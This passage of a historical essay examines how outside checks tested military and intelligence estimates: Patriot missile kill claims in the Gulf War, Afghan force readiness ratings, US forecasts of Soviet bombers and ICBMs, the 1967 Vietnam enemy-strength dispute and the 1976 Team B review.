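| 1992 | 52 per cent | Warheads the Army believed it had destroyed |
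| 1992 | 25 per cent | Warhead kills in which the Army had high confidence |
| September 1992 | About 9 per cent | Engagements with strong evidence of a warhead kill |

These percentages do not all measure the same thing. Davis (1992) told Congress in *Operation Desert Storm*, on behalf of its audit office, the General Accounting Office, that the Army's project manager had counted an engagement as successful if the Patriot destroyed or disabled the warhead, or pushed it off course so that it landed outside a protected area. Israeli assessors counted any explosion on the ground as a failure. The Army could therefore report a higher success rate than the Israelis even if both agreed on what had happened.

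The Army's evidence was also weak. A Patriot missile explodes near its target and sprays fragments, and its computer then records a "probable kill". According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War*, the computer would record a kill even if the fuse went off at up to six times the distance at which it was likely to do harm. Spectators who saw the explosions also took them for kills. Of the 158 Patriots launched, at least 45 per cent were aimed at debris or false targets.

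Davis examined the two documents the Army had mainly relied on. One was a spreadsheet that an Army office had compiled from telephone calls. In several entries, operators reported destroying more warheads than the number of missiles Iraq had launched. The official responsible was not surprised, because he had meant the spreadsheet only to keep himself and his colleagues informed. The other document was a single engineer's draft report on ground damage. The engineer had spent 24 days in Saudi Arabia and visited the sites days or weeks after the impacts. His report covered about a third of the Saudi engagements, and one photograph of a supposedly disabled warhead showed a fuel tank.

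In the draft, the Army assumed that a Patriot had destroyed a warhead in the air if nobody had found damage from it on the ground. But some units had not looked for damage, some warheads may have fallen in the desert, and others failed on their own. Lewis and Postol (1993), in *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot During the 1991 Gulf War*, mention a Scud that struck a building in Tel Aviv on 19 January, before any Patriot was operating in Israel. Its warhead was found intact in a jewellery shop. If a Patriot had been fired at that missile, the Army would probably have counted a kill.

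The people who scored the Patriot had a stake in the result. The Army's small team came from the Patriot program office, related Army offices and Raytheon, which the Army had paid $520,000 by April 1992 for its part in the analysis. Hildreth (1992), in *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness*, written for Congress's research service, pointed out a simpler fault: the scoring system had no category for "unknown". The Army classed every engagement as a warhead kill, a "mission kill" (a diverted Scud) or no kill, and tended to settle gaps in the data in favour of a kill.

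Under this criticism the Army dropped the spreadsheet, collected more records and lowered its claims. General Jay Garner told the House committee that the Patriot had given "a miracle performance", that the Army knew without scientific proof that it had succeeded, and that a war was not a test range. His point about the conditions was fair, since Iraq's modified Scud was faster than the Soviet missiles that the Patriot's designers had planned for, and the Army and Raytheon had adapted the software in less than a week.

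GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (September 1992) reviewed the Patriot engagements in which the Army was most confident of success. It found strong evidence of success in about 9 per cent of all engagements, such as a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments in it, or radar data showing the Scud slowing sharply amid debris. In another 16 per cent it found only weaker evidence, such as a computer record of an interception and no reported damage on the ground. One summary calls the 9 per cent a share of launches, but the figures are consistent only as shares of the roughly 47 engagements. The Army then believed that it had destroyed about 24 warheads and was highly confident of about 12, while GAO found strong evidence for about four. Lewis and Postol note from the full GAO report that "high confidence" meant only that the scorers trusted those results more than the rest.

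It would be a mistake to read these figures as proof that the Patriot missed 91 per cent of the time. A kill leaves strong evidence only if someone recorded the radar data or recovered the wreckage. If *k* is the true share of engagements that ended in a kill, and *s* is the share of kills that leave such evidence, then

share with strong evidence = k × s

If every kill left strong evidence, the 9 per cent implies a kill rate of 9 per cent. If half did, it implies 18 per cent, and if a quarter did, 36 per cent. For the Army's 52 per cent to be right, only about one kill in six would have left strong evidence. That is possible, because the Army used digital data recorders in only three of the 47 or so engagements. These estimates hold only if strong evidence never appears without a kill, which the House committee doubted, so the true rate could also be below 9 per cent. Hildreth likewise concluded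 that the Army's claims might yet prove correct, but that its data did not justify high confidence in them.

Critics who tried to prove that the Patriot had missed faced a similar problem. Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, studied television footage of 31 attempted interceptions and saw 24 clear misses and two or three hits. *Postol's Video Analysis* (GAO, 1992) reported that experts thought such footage could not establish whether the Patriot had hit or missed. News cameras took 30 frames a second, while the cameras used in testing took 120 to 250, and the two missiles could move up to 70 metres relative to each other while a camera captured a single image. GAO relied on these experts and did not analyse the videos itself.

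The experts' objection about frame rate is strong for near misses but weaker for wide ones. Lewis and Postol measured one miss distance at about nine times the uncertainty caused by the frame rate, so a slow camera cannot easily explain it. Their videos are good evidence that some Patriots missed by a long way. But the videos cannot be used to calculate a success rate for the whole war, because they include no footage from one of the main Saudi targets.

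The Army also claimed more success where it had less evidence. Its claimed success rates were higher in Saudi Arabia than in Israel, but Hildreth found the supporting data markedly more complete for Israel, which had set up its own test-range cameras near Tel Aviv. Conditions differed between the two countries, so the Patriot may have done better in Saudi Arabia. But the same pattern would also be expected if the scorers had recorded kills where data were missing.

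### Ratings of the Afghan forces

From 2005 the American-led coalition used a scale called the Capability Milestone system to rate the Afghan army and police units it was training. The trainers were in effect assessing their own work, because a unit that could operate independently was also evidence that their training had succeeded.

In 2008 Congress created an independent watchdog, the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR). SIGAR's *Actions Needed to Improve the Reliability of Afghan Security Force Assessments* (2010) audited the ratings. Arnold Fields, who led SIGAR, said the rating system had not been dependable, and the news agency IPS reported that 67 of 101 police units rated as capable of working independently had regressed within a year. Some of those ratings may have been accurate when the trainers gave them, but with about two-thirds of the units regressing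 so soon, they were a poor guide to which units could be left to work alone.

According to Dawn's press account of the audit, the scale measured equipment and training rather than the ability to fight. Both are easier to count, but a well-equipped unit may still depend on its allies for fuel, ammunition and repairs. An inspection published by the Department of Defense (2009) had found that the Afghan forces' logistics lagged well behind their operations. The coalition largely accepted the criticism of the ratings, and one of its officers, Colonel Dennis Devery, conceded that the ratings had not given a clear picture of readiness.

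In 2010 the coalition introduced a new scale, the Commander's Unit Assessment Tool, and later changed its top grade from "independent" to "independent with advisors". In April 2012 the Defense Department reported that 15 of 219 army units and almost 40 of 435 police units had reached the highest level. The Government Accountability Office found that the changed definitions partly explained the increase, according to a news report quoted on the blog emptywheel. Assessors would have had to rate the same units under both sets of definitions to separate real progress from the effect of a softer standard.

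A second audit, SIGAR's *Afghan National Security Forces* (2014), examined whether the coalition had applied the new tool consistently and how it would keep collecting ratings as its troops left and fewer advisers remained to observe the units. *Watchdog Calls Grades for Afghan Forces Bogus* (2014), a news article on the audit, reports SIGAR's warning that the Americans would have to rely on the Afghan forces to rate themselves and that the Defense Department had no plan to validate the results.

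The Afghan forces collapsed in the summer of 2021, and the Taliban entered Kabul on 15 August. This collapse is only a partial test of the ratings. The top grade described what a unit could do with foreign advisers. By August 2021 the advisers had gone, along with most of the American air support and the contractors who maintained Afghan aircraft. In an inquiry published in 2022, the inspector general named the American decision to withdraw troops and contractors as the single most important cause of the collapse. Soldiers may also surrender because they expect their government to fall, however well they can fight. The 2012 ratings, which put fewer than one unit in ten at the top, were not a prediction that the army could stand alone nine years later.

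The collapse is strong evidence against using the ratings to predict how the forces would do without help, because the ratings left out much of what that depended on. A fairer test of the ratings themselves is whether units with higher recent ratings held out longer than their neighbours under similar attack. If they did not, the ratings had little to do with staying power, even if they recorded equipment and training correctly.

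### What made a check effective

The most convincing checks used a physical record whose errors had nothing to do with the errors in the claim. A bomber's camera photographed the ground below even when the navigator thought he was somewhere else. The Mark 14's depth recorder produced a physical record too, but it was worthless as a check because it shared the torpedo's flaw. For most Patriot engagements the record was missing, so the auditors could show that the Army's figure lacked support but could not replace it with a better one. SIGAR had still less to measure, since readiness leaves no crater. (Nor could anyone hang a net in front of a Soviet missile, and American estimates of Soviet forces were open to dispute for the same reason.)

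The people who checked the claim also worked outside the chain of command that had made it, though sometimes only just outside. Lockwood was an admiral in the same navy as the Bureau of Ordnance, but he did not answer to the bureau, so he could run the test. He was not impartial, since a faulty torpedo would excuse his captains, but the hole in the net made the result hard to dismiss even for people who distrusted his motives.

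Someone with power over the organisation then had to read the result and care about it. Butt's findings reached Churchill through Cherwell, King could give the Bureau orders, and Congress controlled the Army's budget. Such readers can have their own interests to protect. In March 1942 Cherwell, whose assistant had exposed the crews' errors, wrote a paper in favour of bombing German workers' homes, and the physicist Patrick Blackett thought it overstated the likely results by 600 per cent.

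These four cases are well known because the outsiders found something wrong, so they cannot show how often armed forces overrate themselves. A historian estimating that would also need the cases where a check confirmed the official figure, and few people write books about those.

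## Why did US estimates of Soviet bombers and missiles differ, and what settled them?

In the 1950s American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would soon be able to reach the United States with hundreds of long-range bombers, and later with hundreds of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). The alarms these forecasts caused became known as the bomber gap and the missile gap. Both times the Soviets built far fewer than the agencies expected.

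US estimates of Soviet bombers and missiles were assessments of a rival by organisations with a stake in the result, rather than self-assessments. The Air Force was asking Congress for bombers and missiles while it estimated how many the Soviets had, and the Army and Navy were competing with it for the same money.

### How a National Intelligence Estimate was made

The agencies gave the president their common view in a National Intelligence Estimate, or NIE. According to Seidel, in *Intelligence for Defense Planning*, the Office of National Estimates, a staff at the CIA, first wrote terms of reference. The agencies sent in contributions, the Office drafted a text from them, the agencies' representatives reviewed it, and a board of the agencies' heads approved it. An agency that still disagreed could add a footnote with its own figure.

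For most of the 1950s, the armed services supplied the material on Soviet forces for US estimates. Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* explains that each service had primary responsibility for its own field, so the Air Force provided the figures for Soviet bombers and the Navy provided the figures for ships. CIA drafters could amend the figures but had little information of their own.

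Adding up such contributions tended to give too high a total. In January 1960 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his armed forces had 3,624,000 men, while the current NIE put them at 4,325,000. The CIA's director, Allen Dulles, ordered a review. Each American service submitted a new figure for its Soviet counterpart, and the total was even higher than before. The CIA then asked the services to justify their numbers in detail. In many cases they could not, and they all accepted that Khrushchev's figure was substantially correct. The following year the Pentagon's comptroller, Charles Hitch, complained in a memorandum that piecemeal forecasts of Soviet forces were almost always too high. Seidel recounts that the Pentagon wanted a single estimate of the whole Soviet programme, including its cost in roubles, so that planners could see how it would affect the Soviet economy.

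Footnotes, unlike an average, kept the disagreement visible, but only to people who saw the full document. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection by Bird and Bird, reprints a history by the journalist Fred Kaplan. He writes that RAND, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, no longer received NIEs after 1958 and relied on Air Force figures. RAND's analysts had seen forecasts of 500 Soviet ICBMs, so they thought that assuming only 150 or 250 was a severe test of their conclusions. They did not know that some agencies were forecasting 50.

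### The bomber gap, 1955–57

On 13 July 1955, American air attachés at a Moscow air display saw ten Bison bombers fly past, then nine, then another nine. Air Force Intelligence assumed that the Soviets had built about twice as many as they had shown, and concluded that production was much faster than it had thought.

Most of the forecast came from a calculation about the factory at Fili, in Moscow, where all the Bisons were built. Analysts worked out its floor area from wartime German aerial photographs and assumed that it ran two shifts. They applied a "learning curve", American aircraft firms' rule for how output grows as a workforce gains experience, and assumed that the Soviets would open a second plant. This gave about 500 bombers by the early 1960s. American targeting studies had separately found that the Soviets would need about 500 bombers to hit what analysts believed were their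 targets. Both figures assumed that the Soviets were preparing to attack the United States, so their agreement was weaker confirmation than it seemed.

The CIA had no authority to analyse Soviet forces, but its economic division, under Edward Proctor, was estimating Soviet military spending and so had access to the bomber data. His analysts read the tail numbers in the attachés' photographs. They found numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. These gaps suggested that the plant built Bisons in batches of five, not the ten that the Air Force had assumed, and therefore produced half as many.

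The Air Force replied that the sample was too small, but it did not need to be large. If each batch had ten aircraft and the attachés photographed them at random, each photograph would have an even chance of showing one of the first five. The chance that ten different aircraft would all come from the first five of their batches is less than 1 in 1,000 (½¹⁰). The objection works only if something kept the later aircraft in each batch out of sight. Other markings showed when the plant had made each aircraft, and those dates left too little time to build the missing ones.

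By 1958 the CIA's analysis and photographs from the U-2, a high-flying spy plane, had ended the scare over Soviet bombers. Kaplan puts the 1956 forecast at 500 bombers, and Garthoff puts the forecasts of 1955 to 1957 at 700 to 800. The Soviets never fielded more than 150, plus 50 fitted out as tankers.

Some accounts blame a Soviet trick at the air display. The historian Timothy Naftali, in the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, says the same bombers flew round repeatedly, and the blog Arms Control Wonk (2012) specifies ten bombers and six passes. That would have produced 60 sightings, but the attachés reported 28 Bisons. Kaplan says nobody has confirmed the theory. Such a trick could have misled the Air Force by only a few dozen aircraft, and most of the 500 came from the factory calculation.

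### The missile gap, 1957–61

In August 1957 the Soviets tested an ICBM, and in October they launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Kaplan argues that these events let Air Force Intelligence keep its old forecast of 500, in effect replacing "bombers" with "ICBMs". Until then, the agencies had expected the first operational Soviet ICBMs in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. They now expected them in 1958 or 1959.

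The Soviets then tested fewer missiles than a force of that size would have required. A panel of engineers and officers advising Dulles had expected 30 to 40 ICBM tests by July 1959, but by August there had been only 25. The panel concluded that the programme was proceeding at a deliberate pace. In an NIE of February 1960, the agencies agreed that it was not a crash programme, but they still expected the Soviets to deploy their first ICBM, the SS-6, in large numbers. But the SS-6 was huge and hard to handle, and its fuel could not stay in the missile for long, so the Soviets put it at a single operational site and waited for a better missile.

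The table shows how many ICBM launchers each agency expected the Soviets to have ready. The final column gives American analysts' later count, as reported by the CIA's Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter in a history that Bird and Bird also reprint. For June 1961, the CIA column gives the estimate from the main text of the NIE.

| Forecast made | For | Army and Navy | CIA | State Department | Air Force | Later count |
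|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | Mid-1963 | 200 | 400 | 400 to 700 | 700 | 91 |
| June 1961 | Mid-1961 | "A few" | 50 to 100 | 75 to 125 | At least 120 | 4 |
| June 1961 | Mid-1962 | 50 to 100 | 100 to 200 | 150 to 300 | 300 | 38 |
| June 1961 | Mid-1963 | 100 to 200 | 150 to 300 | 200 to 450 | 550 | 91 |

For mid-1961, the agencies were estimating the force that existed that month, which required little forecasting, but only the Army and Navy came close. All the numerical estimates in the table were too high, and the Air Force's last figure for mid-1963 was six times the later count.

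In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate of the current force to between 10 and 25 launchers, which ended the belief in a missile gap. If the Soviets still had only four launchers, even the low end of that estimate was two and a half times the actual number.

### Did budgets cause the overestimates?

The services' estimates differed in ways that fit their interests. The Air Force, which gave the highest figures, could use a large Soviet missile force to argue for American bombers and missiles. The Army and Navy would have lost money to those programmes, and gave the lowest figures. Parkinson and Potter note that the 36 dissenting footnotes in the August 1960 estimate supported the short-term interests of the individual services. The NIEs of the mid-1950s overestimated Soviet submarines and aircraft carriers, which were in the Navy's own field, so the Navy does not seem to have been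 cautious by nature.

Manufacturers also had a stake in the estimates. In August 1958 Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the American Atlas ICBM, told Dulles that CIA staff were misleading him about the number of Soviet tests. Dulles had the claim investigated, but the investigators found no support for it and suspected that Lanphier's sources had counted tests of shorter-range missiles. Lanphier pointed out that a missile needed at least 20 tests before anyone could rely on it, so a country that had tested six could not soon have a hundred ready. He was right that the forecast and the test count were inconsistent, and he concluded that the count was too low. Over the following months, Dulles's staff came to accept that the error was in the forecast.

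CIA and Air Force analysts discounted the Army and Navy's low figures partly because they saw that the two services had an interest in keeping them low. Those figures turned out to be the most accurate. Rejecting an estimate because its author has an interest in it may therefore mean rejecting the best one available. It is more useful to ask what evidence would show the estimate to be wrong.

Budgets cannot be the whole explanation, though. Neither the State Department nor the CIA had missiles to buy, yet the CIA's estimates were far too high and the State Department's were higher still. In its June 1961 footnote, the State Department argued that the NIE should state the largest force the Soviets could have as well as the probable one. Part of the disagreement was therefore over whether to forecast what the Soviets could build or what they would build.

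Budgets explain the estimates of medium-range weapons even less well, because those estimates were too low. In 1960 the agencies expected the Soviets to deploy about 250 launchers for missiles that could reach Europe but not America, but the Soviets eventually deployed more than 700. The agencies also expected Soviet medium jet bombers to level off at about 700, less than half the number in service by 1960. An Air Force that wanted to exaggerate every Soviet threat would not have accepted such low figures, although it may have cared less about weapons that did little to justify its own ICBMs.

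### Hedging, mirror-imaging and bluff

Garthoff emphasises worst-case hedging. Analysts feared that an underestimate could lead to defeat, while they thought an overestimate would only lead the country to buy too much insurance. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the Soviets have 10 launchers, a 20 per cent chance that they have 50 and a 20 per cent chance that they have 200. Suppose also that missing a launcher does nine times as much harm as imagining one. The figure that minimises the expected harm is the lowest one for which the chance that the truth is no higher reaches

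harm of missing one ÷ (harm of missing one + harm of imagining one) = 9 ÷ (9 + 1) = 90 per cent

That figure is 200, although the analyst thinks 10 is the most likely number. A government could reasonably prepare for 200. But if the analyst reports only "200", the government will mistake the precaution for a prediction and may add its own safety margin.

This explains why agencies without a missile budget also gave high figures. As a remedy, the Pentagon asked analysts in 1963 for high, low and most likely figures, so that a planner who needed a single number would not have to use the pessimistic one. Even a range can mislead if its most alarming part comes first. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* criticises a 1999 NIE for leading with the ICBM that Iran "could" test within about a decade.

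Analysts also assumed that the Soviets would behave as Americans would, a mistake called mirror-imaging. They expected the Fili plant's efficiency to improve as fast as an American factory's. In 1954 they predicted that the Soviet air force, which had never refuelled an aircraft in flight, would have 850 tankers by 1959. It acquired about 70. Garthoff blames the same habit for forecasts of medium-range weapons that were too low, because American planners cared most about weapons that could cross oceans, while Soviet planners faced NATO nuclear forces near their borders. Mirror-imaging therefore explains both the overestimates and the underestimates more easily than budgets do.

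Comparisons with American industry could also help. CIA analysts asked American contractors what deploying missiles required, and calculated that 500 Soviet ICBMs would need up to 500,000 construction workers. It was hard to believe that so many workers had left no trace.

Khrushchev's boasts added to the overestimates. In February 1959 he claimed that the Soviet Union had organised the mass production of ICBMs, and the CIA accepted this as fact in a paper that June. Naftali says in the JFK Library discussion that Khrushchev was bluffing because he knew he was behind and feared that the Americans would exploit it. But the overestimates began before the boasts; in the *RUSI Journal*, Verrier traces those of Soviet air power back to the early 1940s. Every agency also heard the same boasts, so they cannot explain why the Air Force's figures were so much higher than the Navy's.

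The lack of photographs explains why the agencies' estimates could differ so widely, but not why nearly all of them were too high. If missing information were the only problem, some estimates should have been too low.

### The British estimates

British analysts worked from raw intelligence very similar to the Americans', and perhaps in some cases the same. *Living in the shadow* (O'Daly, 2016) reports that Britain had access to data from the American radars in Turkey and the Aleutian Islands that tracked Soviet missile tests. The British had also heard Khrushchev's boasts, and had no more spies in the missile programme than the Americans did. Yet their estimates of Soviet ICBMs were more accurate, and O'Daly finds that they did not inflate their figures for long-range bombers.

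American analysts therefore probably overestimated Soviet forces because of the assumptions they used to fill gaps in their information. Poor information and Soviet deception did not make the overestimates unavoidable. An interest in larger budgets may have shaped the analysts' assumptions, but the RAF also had bombers to pay for, so an air force's budget interest does not always inflate the national estimate.

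For most of the period, British analysts were poor at estimating medium-range missiles, the ones that threatened Britain, so they were not simply better at the job than their US counterparts. Assumptions that suited one kind of missile evidently did not suit another. According to O'Daly, the government used inaccurate intelligence on Soviet missiles when it decided to cancel Blue Streak, a British ballistic missile.

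The comparison is only a rough natural experiment, because the two countries differed in geography, strategy and how they organised intelligence as well as in their assumptions. Their estimates were also not independent, because their analysts met to exchange views.

### What the photographs added

By 1960 further discussion was achieving little, because the agencies could fit the same evidence to opposite conclusions. When the Soviets stopped testing ICBMs for a long stretch in 1958 and 1959, the CIA, Army and Navy thought the Soviets had run into problems, while the Air Force thought they had no problems left to solve and were already deploying the missiles. In the spring of 1960 a joint group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites. It confirmed only the test range at Tyuratam, in Kazakhstan, and rated four others as possible. The Air Force still believed the search was missing something.

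U-2 photographs could not settle the question because they covered only part of the country. A simple calculation shows why this mattered. Suppose launchers stand in groups of ten, a force of four has one site, and every site is equally likely to be in the area photographed.

| Soviet launchers | Sites | Chance of finding none with 20 per cent covered | Chance of finding none with 90 per cent covered |
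|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 1 per cent | Practically zero |
| 50 | 5 | 33 per cent | 0.001 per cent |
| 4 | 1 | 80 per cent | 10 per cent |

Photographs that covered a fifth of the area and showed no launchers would be strong evidence against a total of 200, but only weak evidence for 4 rather than 50.

The U-2's coverage was not random, which limited what its photographs could show. It had not yet reached Plesetsk in northern Russia, where the Soviets were building their SS-6 site. The pilot Francis Gary Powers was on his way to photograph Plesetsk and other targets when the Soviets shot him down on 1 May 1960, which ended the flights over the Soviet Union. Officers at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers, also claimed that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barns and monasteries, in which case photographs of empty countryside could not rule them out.

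Corona, the first American photographic reconnaissance satellite, had its first fully successful flight in August 1960, bringing back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together, though in less detail. Day notes in *Of myths and missiles* that this narrowed the uncertainty about Soviet ICBMs but did not end it. The pictures had to cover enough of the country to show that the missiles were absent, which is much harder than showing that one is present.

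By the summer of 1961 the estimates nearly agreed. Analysts could examine the suspected sites one by one in satellite photographs, and found that many were not missile sites at all or that construction had barely begun. They no longer had to infer the size of the force from a factory's floor area or from assumptions about what the Soviets wanted. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, had reported that spring that the ICBM force hardly existed. His report alone would not have been enough, since he could have been mistaken or planted, but it and the photographs were unlikely to be wrong for the same reason.

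Most of the agencies accepted the low figure in September 1961. The Air Force dissented again, predicting that the Soviets would deploy the SS-6 while they waited for newer missiles. Its wider claim, that the Soviets sought decisive superiority, reappeared in footnotes for most of the next thirty years and, in the 1970s, in the work of Team B, a panel of outside critics.

The estimate that cut the ICBM figure also raised the forecast for medium-range launchers, from at most 300 to between 350 and 450. Analysts kept raising the forecast as they saw the Soviets build new sites. In March 1963 they predicted a peak of 700 to 750 launchers, and the Soviets stopped at 709.

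## When has a second opinion failed to correct an estimate?

Satellite photographs settled the argument over Soviet missiles, but without a comparable record, a government can only ask a second group to examine the evidence. The value of that group's answer depends on how the government chooses its members and what it does when they disagree with the first group. American officials had second opinions on the enemy's strength in Vietnam in 1967, on Soviet nuclear forces in 1976 and on Iraq's nuclear programme in 2002, and each time the official estimate stayed wrong or moved further from the truth.

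### A negotiated number: Vietnam, 1967

The American military command in Vietnam (MACV) kept an "order of battle", a list of enemy forces and their estimated strength. In May 1967 the total was 292,000. MACV was judging a rival, as the US Air Force had done with Soviet bombers, but MACV had an interest in a low figure. Its commander, General William Westmoreland, was reporting steady progress, and his staff predicted that enemy losses would soon exceed recruitment.

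Sam Adams was the CIA analyst who pressed hardest for a higher estimate of enemy strength. In *Oral History Transcript* (1984), Adams explained that the question was whom to count as an enemy in South Vietnam. There was more dispute about part-time forces, such as guerrillas and village self-defence militia, than about regular units. According to Harold Ford's CIA history of the dispute, MACV put these irregulars at 112,760 and did not change the figure for over a year and a half. It had done almost no research on them since a team of analysts made a rough guess in early 1962.

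The CIA's estimating staff estimated from captured documents that there were 250,000 to 300,000 irregulars. Replacing MACV's figure for irregulars with 300,000 raises the total from 292,000 to about 480,000, so the irregulars account for nearly all of the gap between the MACV and CIA estimates.

| Date | Source of the figure | Enemy strength | What it counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1966 | National Intelligence Estimate | 285,000 to 305,000 | Regulars and irregulars |
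| December 1966 | Adams | 600,000 | All forces |
| May 1967 | MACV | 292,000 | All forces, with the old figure for irregulars |
| May 1967 | CIA | About 500,000, perhaps more | All forces |
| August 1967 | MACV's deputy commander | 420,000 to 431,000 | MACV's total if it included self-defence forces |
| September 1967 | Agreement in Saigon | 249,000, plus 85,000 political cadres | No figure for self-defence forces |
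| November 1967 | Special National Intelligence Estimate | 188,000 to 208,000 | Regulars and guerrillas only |

Some of MACV's officers did not believe its total. Colonel Gains Hawkins, who ran the order-of-battle section, told the CIA's George Allen in July 1967 that he agreed with the estimate of 500,000 but had to keep the total within 300,000. The August figure in the table comes from a cable by General Creighton Abrams, Westmoreland's deputy. He wanted to leave out the self-defence forces because MACV had been "projecting an image of success" and reporters would draw a gloomy conclusion from the larger number.

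Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, also had doubts, and in April 1967 he asked the CIA for regular assessments independent of the military. That should have given him two numbers to compare. But Richard Helms, the director of central intelligence, wanted the agencies to agree on one number for a Special National Intelligence Estimate. In September he sent George Carver, his adviser on Vietnam, to Saigon to agree on that number with MACV. The check failed because a team that had come to test MACV's figure could now succeed only if MACV accepted the result.

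Carver cabled that MACV was stonewalling, "obviously under orders", and would accept no total above 298,000. Under such a ceiling, the agreed figure is the lower of the ceiling and the figure the evidence supports. It would have been the same whether the evidence pointed to 350,000 or 600,000, so a reader in Washington could learn nothing from it about the range in dispute. After three days Carver gave way. The agreement of 14 September listed political cadres separately and gave no number for the self-defence forces.

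An earlier special estimate, *SNIE 14.3-1-67* (1967), had also left out the irregulars, but said the next one would include figures for them. The table in that next estimate, published in November, showed 118,000 regulars and 70,000 to 90,000 guerrillas. Compared with the estimate of July 1966, the enemy appeared to have shrunk by about 100,000. The text explained that the categories had changed and that the enemy's full strength was considerably greater, but not by how much.

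### Definitions or politics?

MACV had reasonable arguments for its position. Its officers said that part-time forces were hard to classify, that there was little good intelligence on them and that they mattered little in the fighting. The political scientist James Wirtz later explained the dispute as a disagreement between organisations over who counted as a combatant. Moïse, a historian of the war, considers this a misunderstanding. A real difference over definitions would have justified listing the militia separately, but it does not explain why MACV wanted no figure for them at all, or why in November it announced that enemy strength had fallen from 285,000 to 242,000.

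The political motive is explicit in the cables. Robert Komer, who ran the American programme to win over the countryside, told Carver that counting the irregulars would produce a "politically unacceptable total over 400,000". Rovner (2008) argues in *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization* that leaders committed to a controversial policy generally press intelligence agencies to support it in public, because the public assumes that the agencies know things nobody else does.

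Westmoreland later sued the television network CBS for saying that his command had distorted the figures. At the trial, which began in 1984, Hawkins and his former superior, General Joseph McChristian, testified that the ceiling had been artificial. McChristian's successor, General Phillip Davidson, testified for Westmoreland. Colonel Daniel Graham, who had defended the figure in Saigon, told Allen years later that "of course" he had not believed it.

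The CIA had its own reasons to settle. Helms was already fighting the military and the White House over whether the bombing of North Vietnam was working, and he did not think the figures mattered much. Several participants say he cabled Carver an order to accept MACV's terms. Carver denied it, and Helms said he did not remember it.

Some CIA officers also doubted the higher figures. According to an internal CIA memorandum, Adams's colleagues and superiors wanted considerably more research before they challenged MACV decisively. Adams replied in another memorandum that most of the new evidence had arrived in 1965 and 1966, and that the higher estimates from that period were probably closer to the truth. If the evidence was as weak as his critics thought, the agencies should have published a wide range.

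At the end of January 1968 the communists attacked towns and cities across South Vietnam in the Tet Offensive. Carver held that their failure to sustain it showed that the agreed figures had been about right. The offensive is a poor test of the figures either way, because the size of an attack depends on how many troops the commanders choose to commit, and a village militia can matter a great deal without attacking a city. The CIA history judges the agency's figures to have been considerably more accurate than MACV's, though the CIA was a party to the dispute. Some of the officers responsible for MACV's total did not believe it, which is stronger evidence against it.

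### A one-sided second team: Team B, 1976

In August 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders, urged President Gerald Ford to have outside experts compete with the intelligence agencies. Its members thought the National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs) were underestimating Soviet progress in strategic weapons. CIA director William Colby held off the idea, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed to it in 1976.

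The outsiders, known as Team B, formed three panels: one on the accuracy of Soviet missiles, one on Soviet air defence and one on Soviet strategic objectives. Members of the advisory board actively helped choose the outsiders. In *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability*, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (1978) concluded that the composition of the objectives panel had "predetermined" the outcome.

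The panel's instructions pointed the same way. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Intelligence Report of Team B* (1976), which reprints extracts from its report, the panel was to determine "whether a good case could be made" that Soviet objectives were more ambitious than the NIEs suggested. A capable advocate can make a good case for many things that are false. How far a verdict should change a reader's mind depends on how likely the reviewers were to reach it anyway:

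odds after the review = odds before × (chance of this verdict if it is true ÷ chance of this verdict if it is false)

A balanced panel might say "the estimate is too low" 80 per cent of the time when that is true and 20 per cent of the time when it is false. Its verdict would then quadruple the odds that the estimate is too low. If the sponsors had picked members who would say it 95 per cent of the time when it is true and 90 per cent when it is false, the same verdict would raise those odds by only about 6 per cent, however expert the members were.

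The objectives panel reported that the National Intelligence Estimates had consistently underestimated the intensity, scope and threat of Soviet programmes. It mainly blamed mirror-imaging, saying American analysts assumed that the Soviets, like Americans, saw nuclear war as mutual suicide. The panel thought Soviet leaders believed they could fight and win such a war, and that the threat might peak as early as 1980 to 1983. These were mostly claims about intentions, which are harder to check than claims about missiles.

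The Senate committee found that the agencies had sent relatively junior specialists to debate prestigious and articulate opponents. The objectives panel also spent much of its effort criticising old NIEs instead of producing the alternative estimates that the board and Bush had agreed on. In a separate statement, Senator Gary Hart called the exercise camouflage for an attempt to force a bleaker estimate. He pointed out that the military services could already dissent from any NIE.

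### How Team B's claims compare with later evidence

American intelligence agencies overrated the accuracy of the first Soviet missiles that carried several separately aimed warheads, and they overrated it more after Team B's panel challenged their estimate. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, checked the estimates against Soviet technical records that have since become available. Analysts state accuracy as the radius of the circle within which half the warheads land, so a smaller figure means a more accurate missile. The agencies' estimate was about 470 metres before Team B, and later National Intelligence Estimates generally assumed about 400 metres. The Soviet figure was 650 to 700 metres.

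Such an error matters more than it may seem. Suppose a warhead destroys a missile silo if it lands within 400 metres, misses scatter evenly in all directions, and the Soviets aim two warheads at each silo.

| Assumed accuracy | Chance that at least one of two warheads destroys the silo |
|---|---|
| 400 metres (NIEs after 1976) | 75 per cent |
| 470 metres (before Team B) | 63 per cent |
| 700 metres (Soviet records) | 36 per cent |

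The 400 metres is illustrative, because the real distance depends on the warhead and the silo. Podvig notes that the change from 470 to 400 metres did not fundamentally alter the agencies' view of the Soviet threat. It became important when they also estimated the accuracy of the next generation of missiles at 220 to 280 metres, while Soviet planners estimated 350 to 400. In 1981 an NIE reported that a well-executed Soviet strike could destroy 75 to 80 per cent of American Minuteman silos. Podvig calculates that the Soviets barely reached that capability in 1991.

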